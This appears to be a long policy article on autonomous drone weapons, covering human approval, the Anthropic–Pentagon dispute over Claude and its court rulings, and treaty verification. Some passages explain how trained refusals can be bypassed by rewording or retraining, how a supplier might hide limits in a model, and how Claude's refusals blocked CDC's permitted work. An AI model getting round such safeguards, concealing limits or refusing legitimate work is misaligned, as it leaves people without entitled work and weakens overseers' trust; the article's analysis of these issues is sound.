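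Carey admits that the hard part is keeping the map correct during a battle. He rejects simply giving each drone a set of instructions because the commander cannot change them once jamming has cut the link, but the same is true of a map loaded before launch. Only the time limit protects people who enter a cell after take-off, and that limit cannot be shorter than the flight. A Switchblade 600 Block 2 takes 13 minutes to fly 25 km at its loitering speed of 113 km/h, so its information about a cell at that distance is at least 13 minutes old when it arrives.

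The size of the cells creates another difficulty. Suppose a brigade covers an area of 10 by 20 kilometres with one-kilometre cells. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each of the 200 cells needs 100 minutes to review them all, so one person can't update the map every hour. Cells two kilometres wide reduce the work to 25 minutes, but a hospital and the empty fields around it then share a cell, and the brigade must either forbid attacks on the fields or put the hospital at risk. Carey expects AI to draft the maps eventually, with people deciding on each cell. If the drafts come faster than people can study them, the officer will have the same problem as the operator with 28 drones.

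Navigation errors are easier to handle. If a drone without satellite navigation drifts by 1% of the distance flown, it may be 250 metres off after 25 km, and planners can leave a margin of that width around a hospital. Carey would not certify a drone to operate autonomously in a cell where its position is too uncertain. False satellite signals are more dangerous because the drone doesn't detect the error, and it may apply the rules for the empty field while it flies over the hospital.

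### Does human approval give real control?

The case for keeping a person at the point of attack assumes that the person will notice mistakes. The Patriot missile system tests that assumption. In addition to the British Tornado, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, killing its pilot. The system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had been trained to trust its software.

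That training was reasonable for a war with many incoming missiles, but in 2003 coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties and Iraq fired few missiles. If the software mistakes one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, and 40,000 aircraft and ten real missiles come within its range, it will raise 14 alarms, four of them for aircraft. A crew that approves every alarm will be right ten times and kill the people aboard four aircraft. To do better, the crew needs information that the software lacks, such as a flight plan or a report from another unit, and time to use it. The Tornado's crew died because the people on the ground had too little information and too little time.

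Michael Horowitz, who led the revision of Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn studied who is most likely to trust such software too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it somewhat. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too readily, which is called automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make an operator worse at catching errors. But most of the participants were members of the public and nobody's life depended on their answers, so professional crews may behave differently.

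Recent American writing on the subject is mostly argument rather than measurement. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli objects that the phrase "human in the loop" contains "no qualitative threshold for human involvement". He draws a comparison with adaptive cruise control, which maintains a car's distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only on it if the loop covers just speed and distance. DiNapoli would replace the phrase with a standard of meaningful human control, applied at several stages from development to use. Bode and Watts fear that control over loitering munitions is already becoming "more nominal than meaningful", but they acknowledge that public information on the quality of that control is poor.

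Carey goes further, calling quick approval of a machine's targets "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". He argues that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. That is too strong, because a crew with a good link, a clear picture and two minutes to decide can stop a bad attack, and many crews still have those conditions. Approval does harm when commanders rely on it where it no longer works, for instance by accepting less reliable software because a person will check the result.

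Armed forces could measure how well human approval works by slipping known mistakes, such as a school bus labelled as an army truck, into training or simulated missions. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners see, to find out how many they catch. The share of suggestions an operator approves is a poor guide, because an operator who approves 99 out of 100 may be careless or may have excellent software. If the software is wrong ten times in 100, an operator who refuses nine of those suggestions allows one bad attack, and an operator who refuses only one allows nine. Testers could compare results at four and 30 seconds per decision, and with one and 28 drones per operator. Commanders would then know how many drones they can give one person before approval is no longer a useful check.

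## Companies that refuse to supply the firing function

Anduril wants to decide with the military how much autonomy its weapons should have, but the American AI company Anthropic set its own limit. Its main product, Claude, is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon on condition that nobody used it for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon asked the company to drop the condition, and when it refused in February 2026, the government stopped doing business with it. The dispute is still in court.

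### How a supplier can leave firing out

Suppose a software company wants to help the Air Force follow a truck but not attack it. Its simplest option is a contract term that forbids the Air Force from using the software for autonomous attacks. The term doesn't physically prevent such attacks. A customer who breaks it may have to pay damages or lose the supplier, but only if the supplier finds out.

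Anthropic's limit was of this kind, as Judge Rita Lin described it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limit on Claude Gov, the version for national security customers that the Pentagon used. A monitoring feature scored users' requests for risk but could not intervene. Anthropic could not see the requests or the scores, so it could have learned of a violation only from someone else.

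A supplier can also sell only software that does not control the weapon, such as a planning program, or a translator that turns a spoken order like "follow the second truck" into commands for the drone. The customer must then connect the software to the weapon before the drone can fire, though this may take little work. If the planning program produces the truck's position and a recommendation to attack, a programmer could pass both to the release system with a short piece of code. The Pentagon's safety precepts call for separate commands to arm and to fire, but they allow approved software to send both. A translator may need even less work, because a program that can translate "follow the second truck" can probably also translate "attack the second truck".

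Finally, the supplier can train the model to refuse requests to select targets. This stops a user who simply asks, though a persistent one may find wording that gets through. A customer that holds the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can train it further until the refusals stop. Trained refusals can also block work the supplier never meant to block. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

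A supplier has much firmer control over how its model is used if it runs the model on its own computers, because it can watch for forbidden requests and cut off access. Armed forces like this arrangement least, since the supplier could also cut them off during a battle.

| Limit | What it blocks | How the customer could undo it | Would the supplier know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Nothing physically | Ignore it | Only if somebody tells it |
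| Planning or translation software only | The connection to the weapon | Write the missing code | Probably not |
| Refusals trained into the model | Requests the model recognises as forbidden | Reword the request, retrain the model or replace it | Only if the model runs on its computers |
| Access that the supplier can cut | Everything | Switch to another supplier | Yes |

### What each side wanted

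American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, so Claude could help analysts work out who had loaded the truck. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On a natural reading, the ban on lethal autonomous warfare covers configuration (d), in which software picks the truck, but not (c), in which a person approves each shot.

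In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department wanted to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's office is one of the three that must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins.

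Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. He wrote that Claude could not yet do this work reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do, and that the company set its limits because it knew how its models fail, not to second-guess operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly reliable model.

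The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit on how it used what it bought. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. In public, he accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" gets no promise that a person will choose the target, or that the Pentagon's senior reviews will stay as they are. The law of war would still forbid an attack on a hospital, but no American statute bans autonomous weapons. The reviews and the requirement for human judgment come from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon writes and which the White House ordered it to update in June. A supplier that wants these promises could ask for a clause fixing the directive's text as of the day of signing, but the Pentagon could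 reasonably object that it would then owe different rules to different suppliers.

### The measures against the company

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent because they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and essential.

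Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that depended on it up to six months. Hegseth announced the same day that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

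The government's lawyers later described a narrower ban. They told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Under a general licence, contractors could even use it to write code for a national security system, unless the department separately prohibited it.

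In the memo behind the designation, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

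### Two rulings that both stand

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process and had misused the first of the two laws. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down Claude after delivering the model. An update means replacing the whole model with a newly trained one. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a contract. She accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

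On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning on free speech. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk only after it refused the clause, so Katsas concluded that the refusal, not the campaigning, was the cause.

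The majority also thought Claude could be a supply chain risk even if Anthropic meant well. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges noted that the company admits to encoding restrictions into Claude. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design a future model to refuse work the department considered authorised. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covers a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

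Judge Lin dealt mostly with Anthropic's control over Claude after delivery, and it has none. The majority on the Washington court was concerned with what the company could put into a model before delivery. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that Anthropic complained in a court filing that the government had replaced its original claim of an "operational veto" with this claim about changes before delivery.

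The newer worry, about hidden limits, is harder to dismiss. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each Claude model before the department approves it for use. If a hidden limit affected one relevant request in 1,000, testers would need to try about 3,000 varied relevant requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and they would have to guess which requests are relevant. But the same problem exists with any supplier's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Testers can find a limit the supplier has announced much more easily, because they know which requests to try.

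The ruling in Washington lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but not out of the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a prediction, but the split between the judges also makes a rehearing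 more likely.

### The terms other suppliers face

On 9 January 2026, during the talks with Anthropic, Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. A company that signs a new contract on those terms gives up the kind of limit that Anthropic kept, unless it negotiates an exception.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced an agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the department broke with Anthropic. According to Lin's order, the two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called it "safety theater". He had just lost a large customer to OpenAI, which is a reason to discount his opinion. Still, the layer's value depends on practical matters, such as whether OpenAI or the Pentagon runs it, and whether it can block requests or only record them.

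Staff at these companies don't all share their employers' positions. In March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Who may hold the off switch

On 5 June the White House turned part of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. Section 2(c) of the memorandum NSPM-11 requires them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also ensure that nobody can materially modify such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

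It is unclear whether the approval wording covers only modifying a system or also disabling one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies the approval requirement to both. On that reading, a supplier could keep an off switch but would need government permission to use it. If the wording covers only modification, the supplier could not have an off switch at all.

The clause affects the limits in the table in different ways. It rules out access that the supplier can cut at will. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, this means a company could not pull a deployed model from military use on its own. A safety layer that blocked requests would raise the same problem if the supplier controlled it.

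It is less clear whether the requirement affects a contract term. Such a term gives the supplier no power over the machine, but a right to end the contract and demand that the customer stop using the software could count as an ability to prevent use. Based on the evidence in the California case, Claude Gov already met the technical part of the requirement, since Anthropic could neither shut it down nor alter it.

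If a supplier trains refusals into a model before delivery and declares them, and the department accepts the model, the government has known about and approved the system as it is. A truck-tracking model that could never choose targets has not been disabled. Section 2(c) does not oblige anyone to add a firing function, although the "any lawful use" clause makes it harder to sell a model without one. That clause does not forbid interlocks, so long as the government controls them.

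Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies, including when those companies are subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* adds that quickly bringing in several rival suppliers also protects the military, because no single supplier can then obstruct it.

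Section 2(c) exists for a good reason, because a soldier could die if a dispute over an invoice shut off a defence against drones. But the rule slows down a supplier that has found a dangerous fault. Suppose engineers discover on Monday that their target-recognition software mistakes one model of delivery van for an army truck, and 200 drones are due to fly with it on Tuesday. A company with an off switch could disable the function within minutes. Under section 2(c) it would first have to persuade an official, and the memorandum sets no deadline for an answer. The department could solve this by naming an on-call officer who can approve an emergency shutdown.

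### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The democratic objection is that voters elect governments, not software companies, to decide on the use of force. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, calls terms like Anthropic's "reverse regulation" and considers them "undemocratic in origin, brittle in practice". The technical evidence in the California case supports his claim that they are brittle, because the Pentagon could have ignored the limit without Anthropic noticing.

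One reply is that a company that declines to sell something has not decided whether the state may use force. The government can buy elsewhere or build its own system, and Congress can pass a law either way. Gantt proposes legislation, which does not require anyone to give up contract limits in the meantime. The reply is weaker if only one company can supply what the military needs, because its refusal then works much like a veto.

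Whether a military can reasonably accept a company's limit depends partly on the kind of limit. Commanders can plan around a published rule that a model may not choose targets, as they would around a load limit on a lorry. But if officers must telephone the company during an operation to ask for an exception, its executives take part in the decision to attack although they are outside the chain of command. Michael says that Anthropic proposed such calls in December 2025, while Amodei says that the company never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. If Michael is right, the Pentagon had good reason to refuse the calls, whether or not the limit itself was justified.

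The argument for trusting a maker's warning about its model's reliability is that the maker sees the model's failures first. Amodei's warning also lost his company a $200 million agreement, which makes it more believable, though the refusal brought Anthropic favourable publicity. The counterargument is that the Pentagon tests what it buys, and that a maker that cannot see how officers use its model cannot judge the model's safety in a particular weapon.

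The maker and the military are each right about things the other cannot see, so it makes sense for them to share evidence. The maker could be required to give its records of known failures to the officials who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. The dispute would remain if those officials approved the weapon and the maker still thought it unsafe. The reliability argument also no longer applies once a model passes the tests, so a company that would refuse even then needs a different reason.

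Hegseth's remark about other suppliers points to the remaining objection, that refusing changes only who does the work. Refusing may even do more harm if the replacement software is less accurate. In an invented example, the Pentagon plans 1,000 attacks a year with truck-hunting drones for the next five years. The refusing company's software would hit a civilian vehicle in 2% of attacks and its replacement's in 3%. Over the five years, the company's software would hit 100 civilian vehicles, while a replacement that was ready at once would hit 150. Each year of delay would prevent 30 of those 150 hits, so refusing does less harm than taking part only if it delays the programme by more than 20 months.

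This calculation leaves out the soldiers whom the drones might have protected during the delay, which counts against refusing. It also leaves out the effect on other companies. A refusal could encourage them to ask for the same limit, though punishing the refuser could discourage them. Seventeen former national security officials raised the problem of punishment with the D.C. Circuit in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Some people would refuse regardless of the numbers, believing that a person shouldn't do something wrong just because somebody else will. That position is coherent and protects the refuser's conscience, but it doesn't protect the people on the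 road.

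## Treaty proposals, and how anyone could check that firing is disabled

Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon kept to the limit Anthropic had set on Claude, and governments that signed a treaty against autonomous weapons would have the same trouble with each other. Suppose two neighbouring states agree that a person must approve every drone strike, and one of them invites inspectors to examine the armed drones at an air base. The inspectors may not be able to tell from the hardware whether the drones comply. A drone in configuration (c), which fires only when a person approves the shot, can have the same airframe, camera, missile and computer as one in configuration (d), whose software chooses the targets itself. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy might be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely.

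In *Verification Is Possible*, the German physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) writes that armed forces would find software inspections much too intrusive, and that a state could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. He adds that even an honest government has a reason to keep banned weapons if it fears its rival is secretly keeping them.

States regularly respect some weapons bans even though nobody inspects for compliance. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) lists the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers. But an army loses little if it gives up those weapons and an enemy cheats. A drone that can keep attacking despite jamming is worth much more, so a government would want better evidence that others were complying before it gave one up.

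### Bombers with sealed attachment points

American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem in the 1970s, because one type of bomber could carry very different weapons. According to the treaty text reproduced by the National Academies, SALT II, signed in 1979, counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The owner therefore had to show that an aircraft could not do that job, and the difference had to affect what the aircraft could do, so a painted stripe would not have been enough.

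The American B-1, for example, was designed with external attachment points for nuclear cruise missiles. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States declared that the aircraft did not carry these missiles, and the two sides agreed on features that inspectors could check. The US Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI* (2004) lists these features. The aircraft had no large blade antenna on top, its weapons bays were too small for the missile, and covers sealed most of the attachment points.

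The covers caused an argument because the agreement required a "process equivalent to welding", which the treaty did not define. The United States had replaced some covers, so in March 2004 it described the process. Technicians coated both surfaces with metal epoxy, pressed the cover on, and then riveted or bolted it. One point on each side stayed open because ground crews lifted the aircraft there. The United States offered to let inspectors see every B-1 present at every base within about six months, and promised advance notice of most future changes to the covers. It also said that any work to reopen the points would happen at a major repair facility, where the other side would have a better chance of noticing it.

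The United States later ended the B-1's nuclear role altogether. According to Pawlyk (2017), *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes*, technicians modified the external attachment points, cut out the wiring that would have armed nuclear weapons, and destroyed the pylons, the mounts that held the missiles. They converted the last aircraft in 2011. Under the New START treaty, which took effect that year, the Air Force held a one-time exhibition to show Russia that the B-1 could no longer use nuclear weapons, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Russian officials then visited one of the two B-1 bases each year to confirm that nobody had reversed the work.

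The B-1's conversion to conventional weapons could have been reversed. "Anything is possible with money and time," an Air Force arms control analyst told Pawlyk. Boeing's *New B-1 carriage design opens the door to more missions* (May 2026) described a new pylon that uses six of the old attachment points for other weapons, possibly including hypersonic missiles. The Air Force had also converted 30 of its active B-52 bombers to conventional weapons. According to the Nautilus Institute's *After New START*, a December 2024 law authorised it to convert them back if New START lapsed. The treaty expired in February 2026, and The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable* reports that the Air Force now says it is ready to do so.

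Even with aircraft this large, the two sides disagreed about what counted as disabled. In February 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that some B-52s and submarine missile launchers converted by the United States were incapable of using nuclear weapons. The treaties still gave each side time to react if the other began to reverse its conversions.

### What carries over to drones

That delay mostly disappears when firing is disabled in software. The Air Force had 62 B-1s in 2017. If a workshop needed two weeks to restore each one and could take three at a time, the whole fleet would take about ten months. A technician who spent ten minutes changing a setting on each of 62 drones would finish in a little over ten hours. Sending a command over the radio link could be faster still.

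In 2017, B-1 crews were preparing to test-fire a new anti-ship missile that can find and track ships with its own sensors. A B-1 officer told Pawlyk that "no jet has been modified" to carry it, because the change was part of a software update. A Russian inspector examining the covers that year would have had no way to detect that change.

Arms inspectors have sometimes distinguished between weapons that look the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz find no similar measurement for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what a neural network does from the numbers inside it, but their methods don't yet produce evidence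 that all experts would accept.

The bomber approach does suit the unarmed drone in configuration (a). A state could declare its surveillance drones, build them without weapon mounts or release wiring, and let inspectors look. The rules could also protect its secrets, since the *START Treaty Annex 4 to the Inspection Protocol* gave inspectors no right to examine parts of a bomber's interior unrelated to the agreed features. For this reason, Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to check, but he also thinks it is too late for one because about 40 countries already own armed drones.

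The number of drones also makes inspection difficult. Inspectors could hope to see all the B-1 bombers, but not all the drones that Ukraine uses in a month, most of which are small enough to carry by hand. A drone that size doesn't need a separate weapon mount, because an explosive can be taped to it.

### Sealing the record of each attack

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each attack instead of the drone. They were writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other academics who want limits on military robots. Their treaty would require a person to select each target and approve each attack, and a new treaty organisation would check the evidence afterwards.

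1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands given, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records who the operator and the commander were. Each might have to use a personal electronic key to make the weapon work.
2. The console turns the part of the record just before and during the attack into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can rebuild the record from the code.
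3. A sealed device on the console stores the code and the time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design would be public.
4. The console sends the code to another glass box on the drone, which separately notes when the missile left.
5. Inspectors collect the codes from time to time, while the state keeps the records. If they later question an attack, the state hands over that record, and they check that it still produces the same code.

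A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the codes for 100,000 attacks would fit in about three megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photograph. Altmann expects the cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. He suggests waiting months, though probably not much more than a year, before asking for a record, so that its contents would no longer help the enemy.

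This would catch a state that edited a record after sealing it, or that launched a missile before anyone approved the shot. It should also catch configuration (d), in which approval comes before take-off, because the record would contain no picture of the truck when the shot was approved. The video would also show an operator glancing at the screen for four seconds, which is better evidence about the quality of approval than outsiders have today.

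The chance that inspectors find cheating depends on how common it is. Suppose a state carries out 100,000 drone attacks in a year and software chooses the target in 1% of them. If inspectors pick 300 attacks at random, they have a 95% chance of including at least one that software targeted. If software chooses the target in only ten attacks, the chance falls to about 3%. Altmann would therefore also let inspectors ask about suspicious cases, such as a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control.

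The seal shows that nobody has changed a record since the console made it, but not that the record was true. A state could show an operator a staged video and seal the record of that. It could also fly unregistered drones that carry no glass box. Inspectors could start from a bombed house and ask for the matching record, but if both sides in a war fly similar drones, each can blame the other.

Drones that explode on impact are harder still to check, because the explosion destroys the glass box. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station just before the attack, but jamming often cuts the link at that point. If 5% of the 100,000 attacks lost their link in the last seconds, 5,000 lawful attacks would have an incomplete record. A state could hide among these 1,000 attacks that were decided by software. It would seal a fake approval for each, and no record from the drone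 would contradict the approval.

The glass box must also be trustworthy. Proving that inspection equipment works as its owner expects remains an open problem, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). Under New START, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host had eight hours to partly take it apart with an inspector present, and kept it in its own building between visits. Glass boxes would spend years on the host's weapons, some of them at the front. The host, in turn, would worry that a foreign-approved box might give away a drone's position.

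Altmann acknowledges that cheating, and ways to prevent it, still need systematic study. He would start with a voluntary version, in which a trusted intermediary holds the codes and confirms that a published recording is genuine. A government accused of letting software kill a family could then defend itself with its own recording.

### Other ways to check

Engagement records would work only if a state agreed to keep them. The alternatives depend less on the state's own records, but each has a gap that a state determined to cheat could exploit.

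| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | An autonomous mode in the version on show | A different version loaded afterwards |
| Test flights against decoys | A drone that attacks without approval in its normal settings | A mode that only a password unlocks |
| A chip that vouches for the software | An unapproved program running on that chip | A second computer wired to the weapon |
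| Removing AI processors | Most onboard target recognition | Processors refitted after the inspection |
| Visiting test ranges and factories | Large programmes of autonomous firing | Software that practises during lawful missions |
| Examining wreckage | A drone with no means of receiving commands | A drone whose link worked but which chose for itself |

The chip is the most recent of these ideas. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states might use special hardware to prove to each other that their drones require a person in the loop. A processor that could show which program it was running, or refuse to run any other, would solve the problem of software updates after an inspection. But a state could cheat by leaving the chip untouched and connecting a cheap commercial computer, like the one in Russia's V2U, to the release mechanism.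 Engineers could make that harder by having the missile accept only commands signed by the approved chip, though the inspected state usually builds the missile too.

Removing the AI processor is closer to cutting the wires in a B-1. Kallenborn considers a missing processor strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously, but thinks the presence of one proves little. Armies also want the processor for navigating without satellites and for holding a lock on a target a person has chosen. Removing it would make lawful drones much worse, and few commanders would accept that in a war with heavy jamming.

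Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that a ban could be verified partly by spotting large test programmes, because powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials that a state could hardly hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they also called for routine inspection of the places where such systems are developed, tested and made. The argument about trials is weaker now, because a drone that finds and tracks trucks for an operator already runs most of the necessary software. Its programmers could let it silently choose a truck on every lawful mission and compare its choice with the operator's. After 10,000 missions they would know how often the two agreed, without firing an unlawful shot. They would still not know how the software behaves when the attack is real and the link is down, but they would be close to knowing.

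Wreckage gives investigators evidence that the owner did not prepare for them. Kallenborn calls a missing receiver strong evidence of autonomy, because a drone without one could not have obeyed an operator. However, military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and the V2U's wreckage did not settle whether it was autonomous.

### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of their expert group told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report in September 2026. The group had agreed on possible elements of an instrument but had not decided whether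 it would be binding.

Delegations have given little attention to checking compliance in these talks. Altmann remarked in 2024 that it was much less prominent than in earlier arms control debates. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported that some delegations complained at the start of 2026 that agreed wording on predictability, reliability and traceability had disappeared from the draft. Traceability means being able to reconstruct how an attack came about, which sealed records would make possible.

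About 100 states want binding rules soon. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations before the convention's review conference in November. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia has long argued that the existing law of war is enough. Activists blame Russia for most of the obstruction, but say the United States also wants more freedom to develop such weapons.

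China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons but not on their development. Its 2022 working paper, listed in the UN research institute UNIDIR's overview, *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), separates unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. The traits of an unacceptable weapon include killing indiscriminately and being impossible to stop once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it and give up very little.

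The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restrict all other autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a similar treaty that would ban any weapon people cannot meaningfully control.

The treaty's supporters win easily in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The United States supported that resolution but opposed the next one in late 2025. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations, according to the Red Cross, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The resolutions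 are not binding, but the votes show that the disagreement is mainly between a large majority and a few states with advanced weapons.

The review conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that members agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The expert group has two years and may recommend that the result become a binding protocol, but every member would have to agree. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short. The Red Cross said that the conference had missed an opportunity. A text by 2028 is now fairly likely, but a binding one would require the United States and Russia to change their positions.

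Some supporters would rather leave the consensus forum. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University in Sweden, recommends copying the Oslo process, in which willing governments wrote the 2008 ban on cluster munitions with a deadline, voting and help from campaigners. It concedes that such a treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers. But its own research found that the most durable inspection systems arose between adversaries who had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. Austria and New Zealand have little reason to fear each other's drones, so a treaty between states like them would probably set a standard but put little effort into checking compliance.

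### Banning a capability or regulating its use

A treaty can ban drones that are able to choose and attack targets by themselves, or it can allow them and regulate how their owners use them. For example, a state might own an armed drone whose software can choose trucks and fire at them, but with the engage function switched off. Until someone switches it on, the crew fires each missile only after a commander approves.

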